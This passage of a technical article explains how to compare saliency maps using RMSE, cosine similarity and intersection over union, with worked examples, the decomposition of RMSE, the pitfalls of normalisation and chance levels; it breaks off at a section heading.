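# Measuring agreement between saliency maps with RMSE, cosine similarity and intersection over union

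## Saliency maps and three ways to compare them

A saliency map is an array of numbers that records how much each part of an input mattered to one output of a model. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels and the output is the score for one class, such as "dog". Papers on explainable AI often show the array as a heatmap, drawn in colour over the photograph. Saliency maps are also called attribution maps or explanation maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines the explanation of an input of d numbers as another list of d numbers, one for each number in the input. Under this definition, the input doesn't have to be an image. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, applies such maps to disturbances in electrical power, where each position is a point in a signal.

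Researchers often want a single number for how similar two saliency maps of the same input are. Root mean squared error (RMSE), cosine similarity and intersection over union (IoU) are common choices. They measure different features of the maps, and can lead to very different conclusions about how similar the same pair is.

### How explanation methods produce a map

An explanation method turns a model, an input and a chosen output into a map. The simplest method uses the gradient. The derivative of the class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel's value changes, and one backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the absolute value of each derivative and, if the image has several colour channels, keep the largest value at each pixel.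 The resulting map has the same resolution as the image and no negative values.

Grad-CAM works on an inner layer of a convolutional network, using its feature maps, which are small grids that each record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and average it over all positions to get one weight per map. They sum the maps using these weights and pass the result through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. They use the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture, and without it the maps located objects less well. The resulting map is coarse (14 × 14 cells for the VGG and AlexNet networks), so users enlarge it to the image's size, typically by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels by blending neighbouring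 cells.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into super-pixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. They make many copies of the image with randomly chosen patches greyed out, run the model on each copy, and fit a linear model that predicts the class score from which patches are present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. They keep a fixed number of patches (ten in their example with Google's Inception network), and each gets a weight, positive if the patch supports the class and negative if it counts against it. In the resulting map, each pixel has the weight of its patch, or zero if the patch was discarded.

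These methods produce maps that differ in ways that affect any later comparison, including whether values are signed. Grad-CAM's output is never negative, LIME's can be, and a gradient map may keep or lose its signs depending on the implementation. If a pixel is +0.5 in one map and −0.5 in another, it counts for the class in the first and against it in the second, but taking absolute values makes the maps identical there. For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues report one of their measures both with and without absolute values.

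Saliency maps can also differ in resolution. A 14 × 14 map has 196 values. Enlarging it to 224 × 224 produces 50,176 values but adds no information, and the values of neighbouring pixels are correlated. A gradient map of the same image can highlight single pixels. The two maps may highlight the same dog and still match poorly pixel by pixel, because one is a smooth blob and the other is a scatter of points.

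Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative values to zero, so two maps can both be zero over most of the background. These shared zeros lower the RMSE, which averages over every pixel, but don't affect cosine similarity, because they add nothing to its sums. If every cell is negative before the ReLU, the whole map is zero and cosine similarity is undefined.

All pixels in a LIME patch share one value, so a rule such as "keep the top 20 per cent of pixels" will often split a patch, and which of its pixels are kept depends on how the software sorts equal values. The same problem arises when fewer than 20 per cent of the pixels in a Grad-CAM map are above zero, because some of the kept pixels must then come from those tied at zero.

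### Who compares maps, and why

Comparing two methods on one model is attractive because nobody has the true map to check against. An online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, kept by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes two versions of this practice. Some researchers pick a reference method they trust, often an estimate of Shapley values (a way from game theory to divide credit among contributors), and score other methods by how close they come to it. Others compute the agreement among several methods and take high agreement as a sign that the shared result is reliable. Selvaraju and colleagues made an informal comparison of the first kind when they noted that Grad-CAM maps closely resemble occlusion maps (made by covering one part of the image at a time) but take far less computation.

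Other studies hold the method fixed and change the model. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained a small add-on for each of six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people judge AI-generated images to be. They repeated the training ten times per network with different random seeds, then compared maps within and between architectures. Several architectures predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80 per cent of the maximum that noise in the data allows, but their maps generally agreed only weakly.

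Comparing saliency maps can also show whether a change to a model has altered its explanations. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) studied quantisation, which stores a network's weights at lower precision so that it fits on small devices. They compared the maps of five networks before and after reducing the weights to 8 and 4 bits, because a network that stays accurate may not keep the same explanations. The original model's map is a natural reference, which the other kinds of comparison lack.

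Finally, researchers compare maps with data from people. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) uses object outlines from the PASCAL VOC 2012 image collection, and *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses records of where people looked.

Two maps can agree closely in any of these settings and both be wrong. DFKI's catalogue cites a warning by Kumar and colleagues (2020) that checking one explanation method against another may only pass on the biases and assumptions they share. For example, a method that drew the same blob in the centre of every image would give perfect agreement between any two models. Comparison with human data has a different weakness, which is that a correct map can score badly. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct map of that classifier will overlap poorly with a human outline of the boat.

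Low agreement does not prove that any of the maps is wrong, either. In *Unifying VXAI*, the review behind DFKI's catalogue, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that different models should yield the same explanation, since two models can make the same predictions while working very differently inside. On that view, the weak agreement that Re Depaolini and Hasson found could mean that the maps accurately reflect six networks that work differently. Even then, it would be hard to learn from one network which cues people use.

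### RMSE, cosine similarity and IoU

Let A and B be two maps with n pixels each, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be their values at pixel i. RMSE is the square root of the mean squared difference:

$$\text{RMSE}(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

RMSE is 0 for identical maps and increases as their values differ more. If all values lie between 0 and 1, it cannot exceed 1. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), on explanations for object detectors, defines RMSE between a saliency map and human attention data, and presents it as a complement to relative measures because it is sensitive to absolute differences.

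Cosine similarity treats each map as an arrow in n-dimensional space and measures the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i} a_i b_i}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}, \qquad \lVert A\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i} a_i^2}$$

Here $\lVert A\rVert$ is the norm of A, its length as a vector. A cosine of 1 means that one map is a positive multiple of the other, and a cosine of −1 means that it is a negative multiple. Maps without negative values can only have a cosine between 0 and 1.

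IoU compares sets of pixels, so each map must first become a mask: an array of ones, for the pixels that count as important, and zeros for the rest. With $M_A$ and $M_B$ for the sets of pixels marked one,

$$\text{IoU}(M_A,M_B) = \frac{|M_A \cap M_B|}{|M_A \cup M_B|}$$

Intersection over union divides the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one. The score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical masks. The original saliency values affect the score only through the masks.

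Papers make the mask in different ways. Rabbi and colleagues keep the 20 per cent of pixels with the highest values. Selvaraju and colleagues keep pixels above 15 per cent of the map's maximum to draw boxes around objects. *Winsor-CAM* uses Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates the values into a high group and a low group. IoU is also called the Jaccard index. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that the F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, always rises with IoU, so the two rank any set of comparisons in the same order.

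Three further measures appear often alongside these. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two maps after each has had its own mean subtracted, an identity that *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* writes out in full. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the pixels' ranks, so it depends only on their order from least to most important. The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. In the form that Rabbi and colleagues give, it is

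$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + C_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)}$$

where the μ are means, the σ² variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. Software normally computes this patch by patch and averages the results, which makes SSIM the only measure here that takes account of which pixels are neighbours. One could shuffle the pixels of two maps in the same way and leave every other score unchanged.

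### Preprocessing

Different methods produce numbers on different scales, so most comparisons begin by adjusting the maps. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that many evaluation procedures either require a fixed range or quietly assume one. The usual steps are:

- absolute value: replace $a_i$ with $|a_i|$;
- min-max normalisation: replace $a_i$ with $(a_i - \min A)/(\max A - \min A)$, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1;
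- unit sum: divide every value by the total, so that the map adds up to 1 and can pass for a probability distribution;
- unit norm: divide every value by $\lVert A\rVert$, so that the arrow has length 1.

Maps are usually scaled to sum to one when the measure comes from statistics or the study of gaze. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* scales both model maps and gaze maps this way. *Object Affordance Recognition and Grounding via Multi-scale Cross-modal Representation Learning* (2025) also does this, then sums the smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel. This scaling makes sense only for maps without negative values, and *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* converts signed maps to non-negative ones before any scoring.

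The order of the steps can change the result. For a signed map with the values −1, 0 and 1, taking the absolute value and then applying min-max gives 1, 0, 1, so the first and last pixels are equally important. Applying min-max first gives 0, 0.5, 1, and taking the absolute value afterwards changes nothing, so the pixel with the strongest evidence against the class becomes the least important. Rescaling can also discard a property the method was designed to have. Adebayo and colleagues scale their maps to the range from −1 to 1 and acknowledge that this hides the fact that the values from integrated gradients add up to the model's output.

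### A pair of four-pixel maps

The saliency maps A = (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.0) and B = (0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.0) both put most of the importance on the first two pixels, but A peaks on the first and B on the second.

For RMSE, the differences are 0.4, −0.1, −0.1 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.18 and have a mean of 0.045, so the RMSE is the square root of 0.045, which is 0.212.

For cosine similarity, the products at each pixel are 0.32, 0.42, 0.02 and 0, which add up to 0.76. The norms are √1.01 ≈ 1.005 and √0.69 ≈ 0.831, so the cosine is 0.76 / 0.835 = 0.910.

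If the masks keep the top two pixels, both contain pixels one and two, and the IoU is 1. If they keep only the top pixel, A's mask contains pixel one and B's contains pixel two, so the IoU is 0. The rule of 15 per cent of the maximum keeps two pixels of A and three of B, for an IoU of 2/3.

Whether 0.910 is a high score depends on the chance level, which is the score unrelated maps would get on average. For maps this small, averaging the score over all 24 arrangements of B's four values gives the exact chance level.

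| Measure | Score for A and B | Average over all arrangements of B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (lower is closer) | 0.212 | 0.404 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.910 | 0.584 |
| IoU, top two pixels | 1 | 0.389 |
| IoU, top pixel | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.788 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 0 |
| SSIM (one patch, constants set to 0) | 0.754 | 0 |

A cosine of 0.584 for scrambled maps may look surprisingly good. It arises because neither map has negative values, so the sum of products cannot fall below zero. Pearson correlation subtracts the means first and averages exactly zero. (For real maps, shuffling pixels is too crude a test, because it destroys the smoothness that unrelated maps would share.)

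Preprocessing can change the RMSE, but it doesn't affect the cosine similarity in this example. Min-max normalisation raises the RMSE to 0.261, unit sum lowers it to 0.139, and unit norm happens to give 0.212 again. The cosine stays at 0.910 because both maps have a minimum of 0, so each method only multiplies each map by a constant. An RMSE is hard to interpret if the preprocessing isn't reported with it.

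### The range of measures in use

RMSE, cosine similarity and IoU are only a few of the measures researchers use. Dembinsky and colleagues systematically reviewed the literature, found 362 publications relevant to the automatic evaluation of explanations, and sorted their contributions into 41 groups of metrics. Many of those metrics need a measure of similarity between two explanations, which the review treats as an interchangeable part. For maps that give each input feature a value, the review lists the families of measures below, shown with the number of works it cites for each. Some works appear in more than one row.

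| Family | Examples | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and losses, inverted into similarities | mean squared error, cosine distance, Jensen-Shannon divergence | 19 |
| Classification scores on thresholded maps | accuracy, precision, F1 | 14 |
| Rank correlations | Spearman, Kendall's tau | 12 |
| Top-k intersection | share of top-ranked features in common | 6 |
| IoU on thresholded maps | | 5 |
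| SSIM | | 5 |
| Other measures for saliency maps | earth mover's distance, normalised cross-correlation, mutual information | 5 |

Mean squared error, the square of RMSE, shares the first row with cosine distance, although only mean squared error is sensitive to a map's scale. Pearson correlation is not listed by name, even though Rabbi and colleagues and *Bridging Human and Model Attention* both rely on it. The review also leaves open how to combine scores over many images. Dembinsky and colleagues call the mean the most natural choice, but a good mean can hide a few images on which the maps have nothing in common. They add that the lowest similarity on any input can serve as a measure of robustness.

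## What root mean squared error measures

Two saliency maps can differ in their average value, their contrast, or the location of their high values. RMSE combines these differences into a single number, but a short derivation separates their contributions.

### Mean, spread and correlation

Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the means of the two maps, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ their standard deviations (a measure of how far the values spread around the mean), and r their Pearson correlation. The difference at pixel i consists of a difference between the means and a difference between the centred values:

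$$a_i-b_i = (\mu_A-\mu_B) + \big[(a_i-\mu_A)-(b_i-\mu_B)\big]$$

Now square both sides and average over all pixels. The cross term vanishes because centred values average zero, which leaves

$$\text{MSE} = (\mu_A-\mu_B)^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\sigma_{AB}$$

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write the error between two attribution maps this way. The covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ equals $r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$, so adding and subtracting $2\sigma_A\sigma_B$ gives

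$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}_{\text{mean}} + \underbrace{(\sigma_A-\sigma_B)^2}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{2\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\,(1-r)}_{\text{correlation}}$$

*Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) derives this formula for predictions of river flow. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proves it again for neural networks that predict numbers. The formula holds for any two lists of numbers of equal length, including saliency maps.

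The mean part is large when one map is brighter overall, for instance because of a uniform haze. The spread part is large when one map has much stronger contrast. Only the correlation part depends on where the high and low values are, so shuffling the pixels of one map changes this part alone. The factor $2\sigma_A\sigma_B$ makes the correlation part small whenever either map has low contrast, even if the patterns have nothing in common.

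For the four-pixel maps A and B from the previous section, the parts are 0.0025, 0.0058 and 0.0367, which add up to the mean squared error of 0.045. The correlation part, 0.0367, is about 82 per cent of the error, mostly because A peaks on the first pixel and B on the second.

A single RMSE value does not reveal this split. Take a map of eight pixels, four with the value 0.6 and four with 0.2, and compare it with four altered versions:

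| Altered map | Mean part | Spread part | Correlation part | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value raised by 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Contrast doubled (0.8 and 0) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.2 |
| All pixels set to 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.2 |
| One high and one low pixel swapped | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

All four altered maps have an RMSE of 0.2. Most people would say that the first two give the same explanation as the original. The third explains nothing, and the fourth gets one important pixel wrong. Gupta and colleagues warn that this ambiguity can mislead anyone choosing between models by their error, and they compute each part's share of the total error to show where it comes from. Papers that compare saliency maps could do the same with almost no extra work.

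The ambiguity also affects claims that an explanation method has improved. Yan and colleagues trained transformers on eight standard regression datasets, and on all of them the correlation between predictions and targets levelled off while the mean squared error was still falling. Bringing the mean and spread of the predictions closer to those of the targets is enough to lower the error. So if a change to an explanation method lowers the RMSE between its maps and a reference, the new maps may match the reference better only in brightness and contrast, while the same pixels stand out as before.

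Weather forecasters have a similar problem with the mean part. *Forecast verification using information and noise*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), notes that in the tropics, for example, where forecast errors grow slowly, essentially irrelevant changes in the average error can overwhelm every other signal in the RMSE.

### Squaring and units

Because RMSE squares the differences, a few large errors can outweigh many small ones. One pixel that is off by 1 adds as much to the sum as a hundred pixels that are each off by 0.1. With mean absolute error, the hundred pixels would add ten times as much as the single pixel.

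*SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced a method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, reports that a few pixels in gradient maps have much higher gradients than the rest. The RMSE between two such maps may therefore depend mostly on whether those pixels match.

RMSE also has the same units as the maps, so multiplying both maps by 10 multiplies their RMSE by 10. This matters because explanation methods use different scales. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) describes three methods whose scales differ widely. RISE hides parts of the image and records the change in the predicted probability, so its values lie between 0 and 1. PolyCAM, an extension of Grad-CAM that uses all the convolutional layers, multiplies activations and can produce positive numbers of any size. SmoothGrad's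 values can in theory be any real number but are usually close to zero.

Raw RMSE values from two methods are not comparable when their maps have different scales. Suppose a researcher wants to know which method's maps change less when the network changes. If all of SmoothGrad's values lie between 0 and 0.01, its RMSE cannot exceed 0.01, even if the new map highlights a different object. A PolyCAM map with values up to 50 could easily have an RMSE of 1 after a slight change. SmoothGrad would then look at least a hundred times more stable only because its values are smaller.

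### What min-max normalisation repairs and breaks

Min-max normalisation removes differences in offset and scale. If one map equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, normalisation makes them identical and their RMSE falls to 0. In the eight-pixel example, this removes the entire error for the map with raised values and for the map with doubled contrast. It also puts RISE and PolyCAM maps on the same range.

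But the rescaling uses only the lowest and highest values, so one extreme pixel can change the rescaled values of all the others. For example, suppose an object covers 2,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel map, with the value 1 in those pixels and 0 elsewhere. If a copy of the map is identical except that one object pixel is 10, the raw RMSE between the two is 0.09. Min-max rescaling leaves the original unchanged but reduces the other 1,999 object pixels in the copy to 0.1, which raises the RMSE to 0.40. That is almost as high as the 0.45 that a blank map would score against the original.

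Extreme pixels can also make unrelated maps look similar. If each of two maps has no negative values and one pixel ten times as high as any other, min-max scaling puts all its other pixels between 0 and 0.1. With 10,000 pixels, the RMSE then cannot exceed about 0.10, however differently importance is distributed in the two maps.

Low outliers also cause problems. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) studies networks that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. Min-max is the most common normalisation in this field, but localisation often gets much worse on images whose maps have an unusually low minimum. If a map runs from 0 to 1 except for a single pixel at −1, min-max normalisation raises the whole background from 0 to 0.5.

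A common remedy is to cap the high values before rescaling. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a formula that replaces the maximum with the 99th percentile and sets anything above it to 1, because otherwise a map can end up with one bright pixel and almost nothing else. In the 10,000-pixel example, this brings the RMSE back to 0. But the formula divides by zero on very sparse maps, because the 99th percentile is zero when fewer than 1 per cent of the pixels are above zero and none are below it.

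Min-max scaling also hides a map's original strength. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested this with maps that show where a chosen concept appears in an image. Rescaling each map by its own minimum and maximum could look competitive on images that contained the concept, but it substantially increased the activation on images without it, because it stretched weak responses to the full range. Visual-TCAV instead takes its bounds from a set of example images, so weak maps stay weak.

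Even without outliers, two maps can have the same range and very different means. Mahlau and Nolde found that after min-max normalisation, maps with many high values, such as those from Grad-CAM and RISE, still contributed more than others to an average of several methods. The same imbalance affects RMSE. If a broad map has a mean of 0.4 and a sparse one has a mean of 0.01, the difference in means alone makes their RMSE at least 0.39, even if both maps centre on the same dog.

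Other normalisations use every pixel. Subtracting each map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes the parts of the error that come from differences in mean and spread. The mean squared error then becomes 2(1 − r), a rescaling of the Pearson correlation r. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) instead scales each map to unit norm before measuring how much maps change under small perturbations of the image. RMSE then depends only on the cosine similarity and the number of pixels. For two non-negative maps of 224 × 224 pixels, the worst possible RMSE after this scaling is about 0.006, so a score of 0.005 means very poor agreement even though it looks excellent.

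Binder and colleagues avoid this dependence on size by dividing each map by the square root of its mean squared value. They measure from zero rather than from the map's mean because, for the methods they study, zero means no contribution to the prediction. They argue against dividing by the largest absolute value, which is how Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps, because the maximum is noisy and, for normally distributed values, grows with the number of pixels. They consider scaling by the maximum fine for displaying a heatmap, but not for comparing distances fairly.

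### Blank maps, haze and misplaced hot spots

None of these steps solves a problem that RMSE has with sparse maps. For example, a map of 10,000 pixels might have a hot spot of 100 pixels with the value 1 and be 0 everywhere else.

If a saliency map has 10,000 pixels, with a value of 1 in a 100-pixel hot spot and 0 elsewhere, a blank map is wrong by 1 on 100 pixels. Its mean squared error is 100/10,000 = 0.01, and its RMSE is 0.100. A copy of the original with a haze of 0.1 added everywhere is wrong by 0.1 on every pixel, so its RMSE is also 0.100, even though its hot spot is in the right place. A copy with no haze whose hot spot doesn't overlap the original's is wrong by 1 on 200 pixels, so its RMSE is 0.141, which is worse than the blank map's.

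Min-max scaling would remove the haze but leave the misplaced copy's RMSE at 0.141. It cannot rescale the blank map, because that map's minimum and maximum are equal.

Forecasters call this the double penalty. Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, explain that a forecast with heavy rain in the wrong place counts as wrong twice, once where the rain fell and once where it was forecast. Its mean absolute error is twice that of a forecast with no rain. Because RMSE takes a square root, its ratio is √2, the same as 0.141 to 0.100.

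An RMSE of 0.100 may look good on a scale from 0 to 1 even when a map does no better than the reference's mean. The standard check in hydrology is to divide the mean squared error by the variance of the reference data and subtract the result from 1. A perfect match scores 1, and a constant value equal to the reference's mean scores 0. By this measure, the blank map and the hazy copy both score −0.01, and the misplaced hot spot scores −1.02.

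Even if the hot spot has the right size and height, it must overlap the original by more than half to get a lower RMSE than a blank map. In *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, Goeber and Wilson work through a case in which the feature covers half of the area. There the overlap has to exceed three quarters to beat the best flat forecast.

Low-contrast maps have an advantage for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues show by differentiation that, for a fixed correlation r, the error is lowest when the map's standard deviation is r times that of the reference. With equal means and a correlation of 0.5, a map with the same contrast as the reference has an RMSE equal to the reference's standard deviation, σ. Halving the map's contrast lowers the RMSE to 0.87σ, although the pattern is the same. A flat map also has an RMSE of σ, the same as the full-contrast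 map.

Blurring a map has a similar effect, and Goeber and Wilson describe it as a way to cheat. If the misplaced hot spot is spread over four times the area at a quarter of the height and still misses the original, the RMSE drops from 0.141 to 0.112. RMSE could therefore favour coarse methods such as Grad-CAM over detailed ones when the reference map is finely detailed.

RMSE also doesn't depend on how far the misplaced hot spot is from its correct place. It is 0.141 whether the hot spot is right beside that place or in the opposite corner. In *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, Lledó, Skok and Haiden (2024) measure this distance for rain forecasts by computing how far the forecast rain would have to move to match the observed rain. The earth mover's distance is based on the same idea. Haiden and Lledó use a simpler score that counts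 how many points in a neighbourhood exceed a threshold and compares the forecast and observed counts, so a small shift has little effect on the score.

Some people consider a forecast with rain in the wrong place more valuable than one with no rain, especially if the shift is small. Similarly, a heatmap whose hot spot sits just beside a dog's head is probably more valuable than a blank one. But a hot spot on the wrong animal could be worse than a blank map, because it could mislead a user, while a blank map would only be useless. RMSE doesn't distinguish between a hot spot that is slightly shifted and one that is on the wrong animal.

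### When absolute values matter

The best reason to use RMSE is its sensitivity to scale, although this also causes a lot of trouble. RMSE is the only one of the three measures that captures absolute intensity, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the values and intersection over union uses top-k% masks, which keep only their order.

Absolute intensity matters most when the values have units. Some explanation methods divide the model's output among the parts of the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each layer. Binder and colleagues show that if a method divides the score this way and assigns none of it to the network's bias terms, the values in every layer add up to the class score.

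Suppose such a method divides a class score of 8 among four patches of an image as (4, 3, 1, 0). After someone compresses the network, the score for the same image is 2, and the map is (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0). The cosine similarity is 1, and the intersection over union is also 1 because the masks of the top two patches are identical. The RMSE is 1.91, in the units of the class score. The mean part of the squared error is 2.25, the square of the score lost per patch, (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5. The difference in means here reflects a real change in the model, and a researcher checking whether compression weakened the evidence for the class would miss it with cosine similarity or intersection over union.

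RMSE also needs no threshold, and it is still defined when one map is entirely zero, as a Grad-CAM map can be. But the argument from units applies only to raw values from methods that share units. Min-max scaling would turn both maps in this example into (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0), with an RMSE of 0.

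## What cosine similarity measures

In the compression example, the cosine similarity stayed at 1 because every patch kept a quarter of its value. Cosine similarity depends only on the relative values within each map, such as whether one patch's value is three times another's.

### Multiplying a map and adding to it

Suppose someone multiplies every value of A by a positive constant c. Every product in the numerator grows by a factor of c, and so does the norm of A, so the constant cancels:

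$$\cos(cA,B) = \frac{c\sum_i a_i b_i}{c\,\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert} = \cos(A,B)$$

Scaling a saliency map to unit sum or unit norm does not change its cosine similarity to another map. This makes the measure convenient for comparing methods such as SmoothGrad and PolyCAM, whose values differ widely in size.

Adding a constant k to every pixel of A does change the score:

$$\cos(A+k,B) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i + k\sum_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 + 2k\sum_i a_i + nk^2}\;\lVert B\rVert}$$

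As k grows, this approaches $\mu_B/q_B$, where $q_B$ is the root mean square of B. This limit doesn't depend on A. Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean first, which removes k, so neither kind of change affects it.

The eight-pixel map from the previous section, with four values of 0.6 and four of 0.2, shows the difference. All four altered versions had an RMSE of 0.2.

| Altered map | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
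|---|---|---|
| Every value raised by 0.2 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Contrast doubled (0.8 and 0) | 0.949 | 1 |
| All pixels set to 0.4 | 0.894 | undefined |
| One high and one low pixel swapped | 0.900 | 0.5 |

The flat map contains no explanation, yet its cosine is almost as high as that of the map with one swap.

Adding the same constant to both maps can raise their cosine similarity even when their hot spots don't overlap. Take two maps of 10,000 pixels, each with a hot spot of 100 pixels at 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the hot spots don't overlap, the cosine is 0. Adding 0.1 to every pixel in both maps raises it to 0.545, while the Pearson correlation stays at −0.01.

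Min-max normalisation can accidentally create such a uniform background. If each map also has one stray background pixel at −1, in different places, the raw cosine is still 0. Rescaling then raises both backgrounds to 0.5, and the cosine rises to 0.990.

### The chance level

The mean product of two maps equals the product of their means plus their covariance. Dividing by the two root mean squares gives

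$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\mu_A\mu_B}{q_A q_B} + r\,\frac{\sigma_A\sigma_B}{q_A q_B}$$

Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, prove an equivalent formula for comparing researchers' citation records. In their geometric description, cosine similarity measures the angle from the origin, while Pearson correlation first moves the origin to the mean of the values.

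Shuffling the pixels of one map changes only r, which averages zero over all possible arrangements, so the first term is the chance level. For the four-pixel maps A and B, this level is 0.584, which matches the average over all 24 arrangements. If both maps have the same distribution of values, the chance level is the squared mean divided by the mean square, $\mu^2/q^2$.

Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so unrelated maps of this kind have a cosine similarity of 0.25/0.333 = 0.75. Exponentially distributed values, where most pixels are low and a few are high, have a mean square of twice the squared mean, so the similarity is 0.5. For random masks that cover 20 per cent of the pixels, the mean and the mean square are both 0.2, so the chance level is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2.

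With equal distributions, the formula also simplifies to r = (cosine − chance level)/(1 − chance level). Pearson correlation is then the share of the distance from the chance level to 1 that the cosine has covered. The same cosine can correspond to very different correlations:

| Values in both maps | Chance level | Correlation if the cosine is 0.75 | Correlation if the cosine is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
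| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Absolute values of a normal distribution with mean zero | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Random mask, 20% of pixels | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Signed, mean zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

A cosine of 0.75 can mean that two maps are unrelated or that they agree fairly well. To tell which, readers need to know the cosine expected by chance, which a researcher can compute from the maps' means and norms alone.

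No fixed cut-off works for all data. In Egghe and Leydesdorff's comparison of 24 researchers, the cosine that corresponds to zero correlation ranged from about 0.07 to 0.22, depending on the pair. With a different table of citation counts for the same researchers, the range was 0.23 to 0.40. They suggest using the top of the range as a threshold, which excludes every negative correlation but also some weak positive ones.

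Cancer researchers have the same problem when they compare mutational profiles, which record how often each type of mutation occurs. The chance level of cosine similarity for independent non-negative profiles is always above zero, so *The mutREAD method detects mutational signatures from low quantities of cancer DNA* (2020) is wrong about such profiles when it states that independent profiles have a cosine of 0.

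*Generating realistic null hypothesis of cancer mutational landscapes using SigProfilerSimulator* (2020) gives 0.75 as the average cosine similarity between two random non-negative profiles, which is correct for uniformly distributed values but too high for exponentially distributed ones. It treats two profiles as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, and puts the probability of reaching 0.85 by chance below one in a million for profiles with 1,536 entries.

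Unrelated saliency maps are more likely to match by chance than maps with independent pixels, because neighbouring pixels in a saliency map are correlated. For unrelated uniform maps with n independent pixels, the cosine has a standard deviation of roughly 0.25/√n, which is 0.018 for a 14 × 14 map and 0.001 for a 224 × 224 map. Enlarging a 14 × 14 map to 224 × 224 doesn't reduce the standard deviation, because it adds no independent values. Counting all 50,176 pixels of the enlarged map as independent would make weak agreement look highly significant.

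*Distinct mutational signatures characterize concurrent loss of polymerase proofreading and mismatch repair* (2018) estimates the chance distribution directly by shuffling the 96 values in each profile, finding the highest cosine with any profile in a reference database, and repeating this 10,000 times. Shuffling keeps the same values in each profile, so the estimate suits both sparse and broad profiles. Taking the highest cosine each time also accounts for how the best of many comparisons can be high by luck. Reporting the best match between saliency maps after trying several layers of a network requires the same correction.

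### Signs and absolute values

When two maps have opposite signs at a pixel, that pixel lowers the cosine. Suppose two maps have the same absolute values everywhere but opposite signs on some pixels. If those pixels make up a share w of the squared norm, the cosine is 1 − 2w. It is −1 when every sign is reversed and 0 when w is one half, even though the same pixels are important in both maps.

Taking absolute values would raise all these scores to 1. It cannot lower a cosine, because it leaves both norms unchanged and makes every product in the numerator positive or zero. It also raises the average cosine between unrelated maps. If their values are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the average rises from 0 to 0.64.

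Absolute values are reasonable for finding which pixels affected the output, but a poor choice if it matters whether a pixel supported the class or counted against it. A paper that reports a cosine similarity of 0.7 should state whether the maps were signed, because for normally distributed values 0.7 is strong agreement between signed maps but close to chance between unsigned ones.

### Pearson correlation in use

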